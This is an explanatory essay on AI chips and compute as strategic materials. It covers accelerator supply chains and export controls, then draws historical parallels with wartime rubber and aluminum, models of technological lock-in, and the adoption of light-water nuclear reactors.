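# Chips and computing power as strategic materials: concentrated supply, industrial lock-in and government control

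## What makes a chip a strategic material?

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of microscopic switches, called transistors, that carry out calculations. The most important chips for artificial intelligence are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Companies link thousands of accelerators in data centers to provide compute, a term for both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Governments now treat this hardware much as earlier governments treated rubber, aluminum and oil in wartime. They restrict its export, subsidize factories that make it and plan for the possibility that a supplier will cut them off. The US State Department makes a similar comparison in its Pax Silica Declaration on AI and supply-chain security. *If Compute is the New Oil,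 War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, quotes the declaration as saying that the twentieth century "ran on oil and steel" and that the twenty-first runs on compute and minerals.

Oil, though, is a fairly uniform substance extracted in particular places, while an accelerator is the product of a long chain of companies. No one can say what "strategic" means for an accelerator without first understanding that chain.

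### From a design to a data center

Making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialized chemicals, according to OECD figures reported in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026).

Engineers at Nvidia, at its rival AMD, or at a cloud company such as Google first decide what the accelerator should compute and lay out its circuits. They simulate and check the circuits before manufacture using electronic design automation software, sold mainly by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. They also license ready-made circuit blocks, above all from Arm. The finished design is a set of files, which Nvidia relies on other companies' factories to turn into silicon. It cannot send the files to just any factory, because the design tools, the circuit libraries and the factory's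 process have to match.

A chip factory, or fab, starts with wafers, thin discs of ultra-pure silicon; Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are major suppliers. Machines coat each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supply, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto it. The light changes the resist, a developer solution washes part of it away, and other machines etch the uncovered surface or deposit new material there. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. Besides lithography machines, the fab needs etching and deposition equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research or Tokyo Electron, inspection tools from KLA, and high-purity gases from firms such as Linde and Air Liquide. A shortage of even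 a cheap chemical can halt production if the chemical must be extremely pure and the fab needs a long time to approve a replacement.

Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and the leading one is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Samsung of South Korea also works at the leading edge, the most advanced processes in volume production at a given time. Intel is trying to win outside customers.

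A processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, eases that problem by stacking several memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, describes advanced packaging as the step that binds logic and memory into a working accelerator. TSMC's CoWoS is the most important packaging method, though ASE and Amkor also package and test chips. Packaging affects how fast data moves, how hot the product runs and how many expensive components are scrapped.

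Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other operators install the servers with switches, power and cooling. The chips are the most expensive item in an AI data center, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Marciniak's account is secondhand, drawn from OECD reports and company filings, but Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* supports the middle part of it. Nvidia lists TSMC and Samsung as foundries, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers, CoWoS as its packaging technology, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among its assemblers. It also says the chain is mainly in Asia.

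### What "strategic" means in law and in theory

American law had a category for this kind of dependence well before chips existed. Congress passed the *Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Act* (1939) less than three months before war began in Europe. In its current wording, the act's purpose is to hold stocks and encourage domestic sources so that the country does not depend on foreign suppliers or "a single point of failure" in an emergency. The U.S. Code defines a strategic and critical material as one that the country would need for military, industrial and essential civilian purposes during a national emergency, and does not find or produce in sufficient quantities at home. The president decides which materials qualify.

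A leading-edge accelerator would very likely pass both tests, but it fits awkwardly under the word "materials". The act's research provisions concern ores, other mineral substances and farm products, and its provisions for storage, upkeep and disposal suit things that can be kept in a warehouse. The legal test also leaves open the question an economist would ask first, which is why private buyers and the armed forces would not deal with the shortage themselves.

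Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, build a theory on that question. An asset is strategic, they argue, when it has important effects on rivalry between states that firms and individual military organizations will not provide for on their own. They write the idea as a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Ding and Dafoe judge whether an asset is strategic by multiplying three factors: importance, externality and nationalization. Importance is military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit goes to one nation and not to its rivals; it does not refer to state ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need the M240 machine gun, but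 most nations can easily build or buy one, so the externality is close to zero and the gun is not strategic. Published basic science has large spillovers, but they reach every nation, so it fails on nationalization. Ding and Dafoe score integrated circuits as meeting all three criteria from 1980 onward.

"The Logic of Strategic Assets" distinguishes three forms of externality, all of which apply to chips. In the cumulative form, scale and experience raise barriers against latecomers. Few firms can pay for the research and equipment that leading-edge chips demand, and fewer still have the know-how, so a country that has fallen behind cannot count on the market to bring it back. In the infrastructure form, benefits spread to users whom the inventor cannot charge. Better integrated circuits, for example, improve computers, machine tools and robots across the economy. The dependency form concerns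 an essential good with few substitutes whose supply an adversary could interrupt. A small group of foundries makes the chips inside military aircraft, radar and electronic-warfare systems. A contractor that buys from them would bear only part of the harm a cutoff did to the country, so it takes too little care to avoid one.

The infrastructure argument is the weakest of these for chips. Ding and Dafoe cite research which found that semiconductor firms capture most of the spillovers from their own R&D, and if that is right, the firms already have good reason to invest. They also concede that nobody can fully test the theory, because too many other things affect a nation's wealth and power. The theory offers a way to diagnose cases, and its main practical use is to stop officials from calling whole industries strategic.

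In the 1980s the US government made two opposite mistakes about which goods were strategic. In 1986 it designated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models that no country dominated, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Two years later, it emerged that the government had overlooked a strategic material. Avtex, an American apparel company, announced that it would close, and it was the only producer of a rayon fiber essential to missiles and rockets. Certifying other sources would have taken longer than the remaining rayon would have lasted, so officials negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. "Chips" is as broad a category as "machine tools". Several foundries can make a simple power-management chip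 on an older process, and that chip need not be strategic in the way that a leading-edge accelerator is.

### Where the comparison with oil holds and where it fails

Oil also shows all three forms, which is largely why people like to compare chips to it. Ding and Dafoe describe Churchill's choice over converting the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would give ships more speed and range, but Britain would have to rely on distant countries for fuel when it had plenty of coal at home. A government that wants the best accelerators today accepts a similar trade-off.

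The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the fullest case that compute resembles a strategic material. *Compute is a Strategic Resource* argues that compute is useful to both armies and economies, scarce, concentrated and controllable. Its evidence for scarcity is that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation, but the newer GPU also does far more work, which weakens this evidence. The case for control is stronger. Japan relied on the United States for 80 percent of its oil before the 1941 US embargo, and IAPS holds that production of cutting-edge AI chips is more concentrated today than oil production was then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, takes the compatible view that the chip supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors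 to monitor and hard to copy in secret. A government can also withhold chips without a naval blockade. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 accelerator to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

Chips are less interchangeable than oil. A seller of crude who loses one buyer can usually find another. Companies design accelerators for particular markets and software, and a customer who has written programs for one design cannot easily switch to another. Metals are closer to oil, since a buyer can use any ingot of the right grade, whoever smelted it.

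Accelerators lose value fast as well. Leading AI chip designs stay in use for frontier training for around four years, according to research by Emberson and colleagues at Epoch AI, cited in *CarbonPATH* (2026), a paper on lower-carbon chip design. Stockpile rules require planners to assume a military conflict and then allow for the replacement of munitions and weapons within three years of its end. Accelerators that a government bought in peacetime could drop out of frontier use before the conflict began. The 1939 act tells the president to rotate stocks against "technological obsolescence", but for accelerators that would mean buying the whole stock again every few years. An embargo on accelerators would also do its harm more gradually than one on fuel, which stops engines once supplies run out. A country that can buy no more accelerators keeps the ones it has, and the harm builds up with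 each generation it misses.

The third difference is what it takes to keep production going. A fab depends on visiting service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment of its process, as Marciniak notes, so possessing the building does not guarantee that it can keep making chips. Oil fields need experts too, but much of the knowledge behind a leading-edge chip process lies in the habits of large organizations. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth fighters which found that rivals could not acquire such knowledge through licenses, stolen blueprints or even kidnapped engineers.

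According to CSIS, compute has several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centers, rather than a single place that a state could seize like an oil field. CSIS concludes that states therefore cannot dominate through a traditional embargo, but can still apply more limited and conditional kinds of pressure. The United States is strong in design and software, Taiwan in fabrication, South Korea in memory and Japan in materials, and the Netherlands has ASML. None of these countries can make a leading-edge accelerator alone, and each can harm the others.

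### Path dependence, lock-in and what people confuse with them

Whether today's chip supply chain will last is a separate question from whether it is strategic, and economists approach it through the idea of path dependence. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines this as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes and not simply on present conditions. His standard example is railway track gauge. George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually preferred a broader one. The gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment because new wheels must fit old track and each line must connect with its neighbors. In a later chapter of the same title, Puffert (2024) stresses that people in such a process still look ahead and try to do the best they can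 with what earlier choices have left them.

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier or technology would cost any single buyer more than that buyer would gain, even if all buyers might gain by switching together. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, by Farrell and Klemperer, describes how customers then fail to change suppliers when another becomes more efficient. How often this happens is disputed. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, questions whether markets stay stuck in errors that people know about and could fix. As Puffert reports their argument, the owner of a better product can sell below cost at first to win early buyers, then recover the money later. If even that would be unprofitable, switching costs more than it is worth and staying is efficient. Puffert replies that people seldom know the payoffs of a new technology in advance, so lock-in can set in before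 anyone could have known better. On either view, anyone who claims that AI developers are locked in to a supplier must show what switching would cost and who would have to switch together, not just that a better alternative exists.

A high market share does not show that buyers are locked in. A seller may hold nearly the whole market because its product is the best this year, and lose it next year if buyers can leave freely. According to Klemperer (2005) in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, a switching cost arises when a buyer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to make it again for another. Buyers can face switching costs even when no seller dominates the market, as bank customers do when moving their accounts is a nuisance.

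Dependence on one territory is different from dependence on one supplier. Avtex was a sole supplier, but it was on American soil. Buyers of accelerators may have a choice of designers but very little choice of where the chips are made. If an AI company switches from Nvidia's accelerators to Google's, it pays the switching cost of rewriting its software and retraining its engineers, and Nvidia's market share falls a little. But TSMC makes the chips for both, so the company relies on Taiwan about as much as before. If TSMC moved more of its production abroad, dependence on Taiwan would fall while TSMC's market share stayed the same.

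## What did wartime demand do to rubber and aluminum?

A few years of war can determine who makes a material for decades afterwards. The process usually starts when military planners forecast that a war would use far more of the material than the country produces, or would cut off imports it relies on. Private companies are slow to build plants for that demand, because the war may not come, and if it does, they may have no buyers once it ends. So the government lends the money, or pays for the plant itself and hires a company to run it. After the war, there is more capacity than civilians want, and the government owns much of it. Officials then largely decide who owns the industry by choosing the buyers, prices and payment terms.

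During the Second World War, the United States government financed industrial plants mainly through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of a federal lending agency called the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC). Jesse Jones, who controlled the RFC throughout the war, later counted more than $9 billion that the Defense Plant Corporation had invested in plants. By his estimate, this investment covered 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber capacity at the end of the war, 71 percent of its capacity for aircraft and aircraft engines, and 58 percent of its capacity for aluminum metal. Private companies as a group invested too little between 1942 and 1945 even to replace what wore out.

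In rubber the forecasts were right, and much of the reluctance to build came from Jones himself.

### Three ways to prepare for a rubber cutoff

Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and soon held almost all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. The United States lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). Tires accounted for about 70 percent of American rubber use, and no other material could replace rubber in them. A year's output from the sources still open to the Allies in Africa and Latin America would have met American demand for about two weeks.

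Many people had predicted this. Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, warned in a 1930 report that rubber would quickly become scarce if shipping from the region were cut off. Planners knew the country could prepare by stockpiling natural rubber, growing a different plant that yields rubber, or making synthetic rubber.

Stockpiling rubber was the simplest option, since it needed no new crop or untried chemistry. The reserve grew from about 126,000 long tons (2,240 pounds each) in 1939 to a peak of 634,000 in April 1942, against a target of 1.2 million that officials had set in June 1941. The peak was less than ten months' use at the 1941 rate. Jones tightly limited the price that the government's buying company could offer. He also refused to pay for rail freight from San Francisco, so ships had to carry their rubber through the Panama Canal to New York and made fewer trips to Asia.

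Jones argued after the war that aggressive bidding would have backfired, because growers would have held back their rubber in the hope of still higher prices. That argument is plausible when the sellers are a cartel, but Field points out that Jones could counter the cartel by threatening to build synthetic rubber plants, and that he told President Roosevelt in September 1940 that the growers were extremely anxious to sell.

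The alternative plant was guayule, a shrub of the Mexican and Texan drylands. In 1910 wild guayule supplied the raw material for almost a fifth of American rubber goods. Eisenhower's report proposed a subsidy for 400,000 acres of it, enough to produce about 71,400 long tons of rubber a year, but rubber prices collapsed in the Depression and nobody acted. Field calculates that if farmers had planted 100,000 acres a year from 1935, the harvests would have replaced about a third of the synthetic rubber the country made during the war. Congress funded guayule in March 1942, three weeks after Singapore fell, but the plant takes four years to mature. Farmers soon wanted their land back for more profitable crops and plowed most of the guayule under before it had yielded much.

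That left synthetic rubber. The general-purpose kind, which Americans called GR-S, combines two chemicals, butadiene and styrene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so hardly anyone had made it in bulk. By November 1940 the government was planning a program based on a design from Standard Oil of New Jersey. Jones cancelled it in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on "expensive plants" outside an emergency, and his office claimed that the rubber in store would last three years. A month later he offered four tire companies money for small trial plants, but nothing for butadiene. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, no one had started to build a butadiene plant, and the first did not open until April 1943.

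Guayule, a rubber-producing shrub, had to be planted at least four years before Asian rubber imports were cut off. The United States could add to its stockpile only until the last ship left Asia. Synthetic rubber was the only one of the three remedies that the country could still start after the cutoff, which is a large part of why it relied on synthetics, although they took about two years to produce in quantity.

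### What a larger stockpile would have cost

Field asks what it would have cost to buy enough natural rubber in advance to replace all the synthetic rubber made during the war (about 3 billion pounds, or 1.34 million long tons). Before the war, natural rubber sold for 20 cents a pound or less.

- Stockpile: 3 billion pounds × $0.20 = $600 million. Moving the rubber into and out of warehouses adds about $160 million, and four years of storage adds $20 million. The total is $780 million.
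- Synthetic: the 51 plants cost $700 million to build. Running them cost about $2 million a day, or $1.46 billion over two years. The total is $2.16 billion.

On these figures the stockpile would have saved $1.38 billion. It would also have provided better rubber than GR-S, which manufacturers had to blend with natural rubber for almost every product. The blends could take up to a third more labor to work, and airplane tires often had to be made entirely of natural rubber.

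The stockpile would have cost as much as the synthetic program only if rubber had averaged 66 cents a pound, more than three times the prewar price. The price still looks like the weakest assumption, because an order this size was bound to raise it, but Field notes that the plantations had ample spare capacity, which the cartel existed to hold back.

Timing is more of a problem. The extra rubber amounted to more than everything the United States imported in 1941, itself a year of heavy buying, and ships were already scarce by then. To store it all by early 1942, buyers would have had to begin around 1939 or 1940. But natural rubber keeps for only three to five years, so some of the earliest purchases would have been near the end of their storage life when the factories needed them. The calculation also leaves out interest and assumes that somebody in 1939 knew roughly how much rubber a war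 of unknown length would use. It gives the synthetic plants no value after 1945, although they kept making rubber for years. A much larger stockpile still appears worth buying, but these problems make the saving of $1.38 billion look more like an upper limit than an estimate.

Rubber keeps for about as long as an accelerator stays in frontier use. A planner could replace old rubber with new rubber of the same kind, but anyone rotating a stock of accelerators has to guess which newer design users will want.

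### Where the synthetic plants ended up

The government built a synthetic rubber industry that was producing GR-S in volume by 1944. In 1943, however, it delivered less than half of the 400,000 long tons officials had promised. Field argues that the shortage made an invasion of France nearly impossible that year. He treats the rise in rubber consumption from 1943 to 1944 as the amount an invasion required, subtracts the entire remaining stock of natural rubber, and finds a shortfall of roughly 83,000 long tons. There is reason to be cautious about this estimate, since consumption also rose in 1944 because more rubber was available. A shortage of landing craft also stood in the way of an invasion.

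Much of the delay came from the choice of raw material. Butadiene can be made from petroleum or alcohol, and Standard Oil's design used only petroleum. An oil company had good reason to prefer petroleum, since a rubber industry would buy its refinery byproducts after the war. But the petroleum process was untested and its plants were harder to build. Officials let alcohol into the program only in 1942, when they were desperate, and the alcohol plants then made about three-quarters of the butadiene produced up to June 1944.

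After the war, petroleum became the main feedstock for synthetic rubber, probably because of its cost and not because the emergency program had locked the industry into a method proposed by its most interested supplier. Alcohol was cheap during the war because of farm surpluses left from the Depression, but petroleum was cheaper in the long run. Private owners would probably have moved to it whichever method the government had picked. The war did give the United States a large synthetic rubber industry, and gave it one early.

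The government kept the synthetic rubber plants for a decade after the war. It still had them when the Korean War began in 1950, but it rushed to buy natural rubber because synthetic rubber could not replace it in every use. In 1953 Congress authorized the sale of the plants, and in 1955 rubber, oil and chemical companies bought most of them. Many of these companies had been running the plants for the government all along.

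### Aluminum: new plants for new owners

Unlike rubber, aluminum could be made in the United States, but the country relied on one company for it. From 1909 until 1940, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only American producer of primary aluminum, which is made from ore rather than melted scrap. Even counting imports, Alcoa held over 90 percent of the market. The Justice Department sued in 1937, and in 1945 an appeals court ruled that Alcoa had an illegal monopoly. The court postponed deciding on a remedy because the government by then owned many aluminum plants and nobody knew who would get them.

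Knox (1950), the judge who eventually took up that question in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, listed government plants that had cost $620 million. They covered every stage of production. Refineries extract an oxide called alumina from the ore, smelters pass an electric current through it to free the metal, and mills turn the metal into sheet, rod and other products. The nine government smelters could make 1.34 billion pounds a year, nearly three times what Alcoa's own smelters could make in 1940. Alcoa had built and operated eight of the nine.

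Only four of these smelters, with about two-fifths of the capacity, stayed in the aluminum industry. The rest went to buyers outside it or at first found no buyer. Making a pound of aluminum takes about ten kilowatt-hours of electricity, and Knox estimated that a smelter paying more than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour could not compete. The government can run a plant on expensive power during a war, but a commercial owner cannot, so a surplus factory may be worth very little even when its machinery is nearly new.

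In 1944, Congress ordered officials to dispose of the aluminum plants in a way that encouraged competition. The War Assets Administration, the agency in charge, put that aim ahead of getting its money back. Most of the best plants went to Reynolds and Kaiser. Reynolds, a foil maker, had begun smelting in 1941 with an RFC loan, and Kaiser was new to the business. Both leased their main plants in 1946 and bought them in 1949.

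The government sold the plants on generous terms. Buyers paid 5 percent down and the balance over twenty-five years at 4 percent interest, and they could pay in metal for the government stockpile. Reynolds owed about $52 million on five plants it bought in December 1949, which implies a price of about $55 million including the down payment. Those plants had cost the government $167 million. Kaiser's debt on the three main plants it bought that summer implies a price of about $34 million, compared with an original cost of $98 million. Each company therefore paid roughly a third of the wartime cost. That comparison overstates the discount, because wartime construction was expensive and the plants had aged. Knox used the fairer measure of depreciated value and still found that Reynolds had paid $45.5 million too little for its 1949 purchases and Kaiser $27.3 million too little. Alcoa had also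 received government help, through special wartime write-offs that cut its taxes by about $139 million.

By the time of the ruling, Alcoa had 51 percent of American smelting capacity, Reynolds 31 percent and Kaiser 18 percent. The Justice Department wanted Alcoa broken up further, but Judge Knox refused. He reasoned that Alcoa had only one modern alumina plant and one research organization, and that a new company split from it might well fail against two rivals that had bought their plants so cheaply. He also thought national security required strong producers. He did order Alcoa's main shareholders to give up their stock in either Alcoa or its Canadian sister company, Aluminium Limited, and he struck down license terms that gave Alcoa free use of its rivals' improvements to certain patents. He gave the Justice Department five years to ask for further remedies.

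It is less clear whether aluminum buyers gained as much as Reynolds and Kaiser did. In 1949 Kaiser spent 11.6 cents on materials, power and plant expenses to make a pound of metal, against 10.5 cents for Alcoa. If Alcoa had cut its prices hard, it might have ruined Kaiser, and it would then have faced a judge with the power to break it up. The policy therefore gave the lowest-cost producer a reason to keep prices high enough for its weaker rivals to survive. Fabricators without their own smelters had the most to lose, since Alcoa sold them 82 percent of the American primary metal they bought. Knox did not think Alcoa's price leadership in primary metal mattered much, because Reynolds and Kaiser used most of their output in their own mills. That fairly describes how the three big companies competed, but it did little to help small firms that had to buy their metal from one of them.

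A shortage could also explain the firm prices. Demand exceeded supply for nearly all of the next six years, and prices tend to stay high in a shortage however many sellers there are. The court records do not separate the effect of the shortage from that of the number of sellers.

The aluminum disposal is a poor model for creating a rival to TSMC because the know-how to run a leading-edge fab is harder for a newcomer to acquire. The basic patents on alumina refining and smelting had expired by 1906, Alcoa licensed its later ones, and many managers at Reynolds and Kaiser had trained at Alcoa. A newcomer could take over a smelter and run it using a sixty-year-old method.

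### Korea: expansion without government ownership

When the Korean War began, the government wanted much more aluminum, but this time it relied on companies to build the smelters with their own money. *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (Cashin, 1957), a later ruling in the same case, describes the terms. Because companies feared that demand would end, the government promised to buy, at the going price, whatever they could not sell or use, up to five years' worth of full production. They could also write off most of the cost of a smelter against tax in five years, commonly 80 to 85 percent, and the government would guarantee loans in some cases. In exchange, the government could claim the metal first, and the companies had to offer a share of their output to independent fabricators, for fifteen years beyond the first five.

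Under these contracts Alcoa agreed to add 410 million pounds of yearly capacity, Reynolds 360 million and Kaiser 456 million. Alcoa got a third of the new capacity, though it had half of the old, so the program kept shifting the industry's capacity toward Reynolds and Kaiser, the two companies that the disposal had set up. By September 1955 Alcoa's share of smelting equipment was down to 44 percent, and Reynolds and Kaiser had about 26 percent each. The remaining 4 percent belonged to the copper company Anaconda, which had used the tax break but turned down a purchase contract because it did not want to sell to independent fabricators.

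Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when there is a single seller. For American smelting capacity, the index fell from 10,000 in 1940 to about 3,900 at the time of Knox's ruling and about 3,300 in 1955. Most of this decline came from the disposal of the war plants. The Korean program greatly enlarged the industry but barely changed which companies were in it.

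Some small companies failed to enter aluminum production because they could not make a profit or raise the money. Apex, a scrap smelter worth $4.3 million, planned facilities that would cost $85 million. It decided that it could not make a profit at 18 cents a pound with plants built at 1951 prices, and it gave up when the government would not pay its costs plus a profit. A government promise to buy also did not help a small company much if no bank would lend against it. Wheland, a machinery maker similar in size to Apex, was offered a purchase contract without a loan guarantee and could not raise the money. Harvey, a fabricator worth just under $25 million, got a contract that included the guarantee and was planning a $65 million smelter in Oregon.

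Other companies applied too late. Revere, a copper and brass company, applied for the tax break in August 1955, and the government closed the program in September because it expected to have enough aluminum. Revere complained that every other company in the business, or about to enter it, had received help that Revere could no longer get. It was no weaker a candidate than some of the companies that had received the tax break. This is an example of path dependence, since the order in which companies applied affected who could afford to compete.

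A similar promise would be harder to make for chips. The government could stockpile unsold aluminum and use it years later, so its promise cost little more than storage and interest. Unsold accelerators would not stay useful that long, and unused fab time cannot be stored at all.

### Did the war make factories more productive?

People who favor large government orders often cite the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as cumulative output grows. American war production seems to offer good examples, with workers building each batch of ships or aircraft faster than the last. If that experience carried over into peacetime, the war left better manufacturers as well as more plants.

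Field finds that the overall record was worse than this suggests. Total factor productivity, which measures output against the combined input of labor and capital, fell in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1948, and the fall was sharper between 1941 and 1945. He attributes it mainly to companies switching from goods they knew well to weapons they had hardly made before. Learning made up for only part of the loss, because the military kept introducing new models and dropping old ones, and companies had to start again each time.

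The rubber shortage contributed to the decline in productivity. Tire factories used more labor on blended rubber, and the synthetic plants competed with other war industries for valves, pumps and stainless steel. To save tires, the government rationed gasoline and set a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which made it harder for people to get to work. Field treats the shortage as one of several aggravating causes and does not estimate how much of the decline came from it.

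A plant that builds the same aircraft for two years can improve a great deal while productivity falls across manufacturing, because so many other plants are just starting to learn how to make a new product. Because much of this learning is specific to the product, the lasting gain from a wartime order depends on whether anyone still wants that product after the war. Aluminum makers could still use in 1946 what they had learned in 1944, because the metal was the same, but much of what an aircraft plant knew about a particular bomber was no longer useful once the orders stopped.

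## How can an early purchase fix a technology for decades?

What aluminum makers learned in the war stayed useful to them. Such learning can lower a company's costs and also influence what later customers buy. When a design gets better or cheaper as more people use it, a large early purchase makes it more attractive to everyone who buys later. Governments often make that purchase. A navy can therefore unintentionally determine which technology civilians use, for reasons that have little to do with civilian needs.

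### A market that 21 orders can settle

The standard account is a model from Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. The final version, published in 1989, has over 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

Two designs, A and B, compete to replace an outdated machine. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Each buys whichever design is worth more to them that day and keeps it. Half of the buyers lean toward A, valuing it at 10 and B at 8. The other half lean toward B and have the opposite values. Each earlier sale of a design adds 0.1 to its value for everybody, perhaps because engineers have fixed its faults or, as with Nvidia's software, because other users have written programs for it. A buyer who leans toward B therefore compares two sums:

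- value of A = 8 + 0.1 × (earlier sales of A)
- value of B = 10 + 0.1 × (earlier sales of B)

Once A leads by more than 20 sales, it is worth more than B even to buyers who lean toward B. Buyers who lean toward A already buy it, so from then on everybody buys A and every sale widens the lead. The same happens with B if it gets more than 20 sales ahead.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, treats design A's sales lead over its rival as a random walk between two barriers, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game that ends when one player is broke. If the designs start level, each has an even chance of winning, and the contest lasts 441 sales on average. If A starts with a lead of x sales, its chance of winning is (x + 21)/42, assuming that a buyer who values the two equally keeps to their first preference. A military order for 10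 units of A before the first civilian sale raises its chance to 74 percent, and an order for 21 units makes A certain to win. The order can be tiny compared with later sales because it only has to outweigh the difference in buyers' tastes.

Neither design is better in this example, so buyers as a group lose little whichever one wins. They can lose a lot if the designs improve at different rates. Suppose every buyer values A at 10 and B at 8 at first, and each sale adds 0.1 to A or 0.3 to B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 50 sales, A is worth 15. B would have been worth 23 after the same number of sales, but it has had none, so it is still worth 8 and no buyer gains by being the first to choose it.

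A government could pay buyers to take B until it caught up. After 10 sales of A, that would cost about 17 in total, in the same units of value. After 50 sales it would cost about 85, and a subsidy of less than 7 would not change the next buyer's choice. Arthur concludes that timing is all-important, so a government that favors a technology should tilt the market toward it at the outset. He concedes that officials may not know which technology deserves the help.

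The result depends on some strong assumptions. If the designs stopped improving after 15 sales each, A could never gain more than 1.5, too little to win over a buyer who prefers B by 2. Both designs would then survive, whatever the military ordered. The result also assumes that civilians benefit fully from what engineers learn from the military's units. If only half of the benefit carried over, the military would have to buy 41 units to settle the market in the first example. How much carried over is also the main question about military purchases of early chips.

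### Why an unused design cannot prove itself

Arthur assumes that buyers know exactly what each design is worth when they choose. Real buyers often do not, and *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) draws on a second mechanism, which depends on this uncertainty. The paper compares choosing a technology to playing a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. The player does not know the rates and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. Each pull on a doubtful arm uses up a turn that could have gone to a familiar one, so a sensible player eventually stops experimenting. If the best arm happened to pay badly at first, the player may give it up for good and never discover the mistake.

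Suppose a better design succeeds in two trials out of three, and a planner drops any design that fails its first two trials. The planner will drop the better design one time in nine.

Putting one authority in charge does not guarantee the right choice. In his doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, Cowan modeled a central planner who picks one technology in each period, when technologies improve with use. The planner can accept a worse machine now for the sake of later users, which no single buyer in Arthur's model will do. But the planner must also decide when to stop testing, and may stop too soon.

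### From submarines to power stations

Cowan applied both ideas to the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Its rivals in the early 1950s included reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Others used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas or liquid sodium to carry off the heat. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Governments had backed gas-cooled and heavy-water designs because they suited the production of plutonium for weapons.

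The US Navy wanted a reactor that could drive a submarine. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its reactor program, chose the light-water design before engineers had finished studying some of the other options. The navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in one submarine, the USS *Seawolf*, but that reactor was less reliable. Rickover probably gave low priority to efficient use of fuel and easy handling of waste, which matter a good deal to an electric utility.

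The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In Cowan's account, the rivalry that followed put the United States in a hurry to show that it led in civilian nuclear power too. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to do more research before building a plant, but others overruled it. Rickover had been developing a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When that project was in danger, he offered to build a civilian plant instead, partly because the navy could apply the lessons to a later carrier. The plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a light-water reactor.

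By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric (GE), the two main suppliers, had finished or begun only eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. They had learned most of what they knew about building reactors at the navy's expense.

The two companies then paid to extend their lead. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Energy Department, describes how GE began in 1963 to sell complete "turnkey" plants at a fixed price and covered any cost overruns itself, and how Westinghouse soon did the same. For Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the first of these plants, GE promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the cost the AEC had quoted a year earlier. The companies lost heavily on the 14 turnkey plants, but many utilities took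 the low prices as a guide to what a reactor would really cost and kept ordering after the fixed-price offers ended.

Utilities ordered nuclear reactors with almost no operating experience to guide them. They had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants came online at the end of the 1960s. Cowan notes that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926 megawatts.

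Europe also adopted light-water reactors. American subsidies there covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. France had its own gas-graphite design and hoped other European countries would adopt it, but it eventually switched to light water too. Utilities in Europe and the United States took each other's orders as a sign that light water was good. France's switch is hard to explain if the first military customer decides everything, because French military demand had favored a different reactor. The switch fits Arthur's model better if a technology's lead is measured worldwide.

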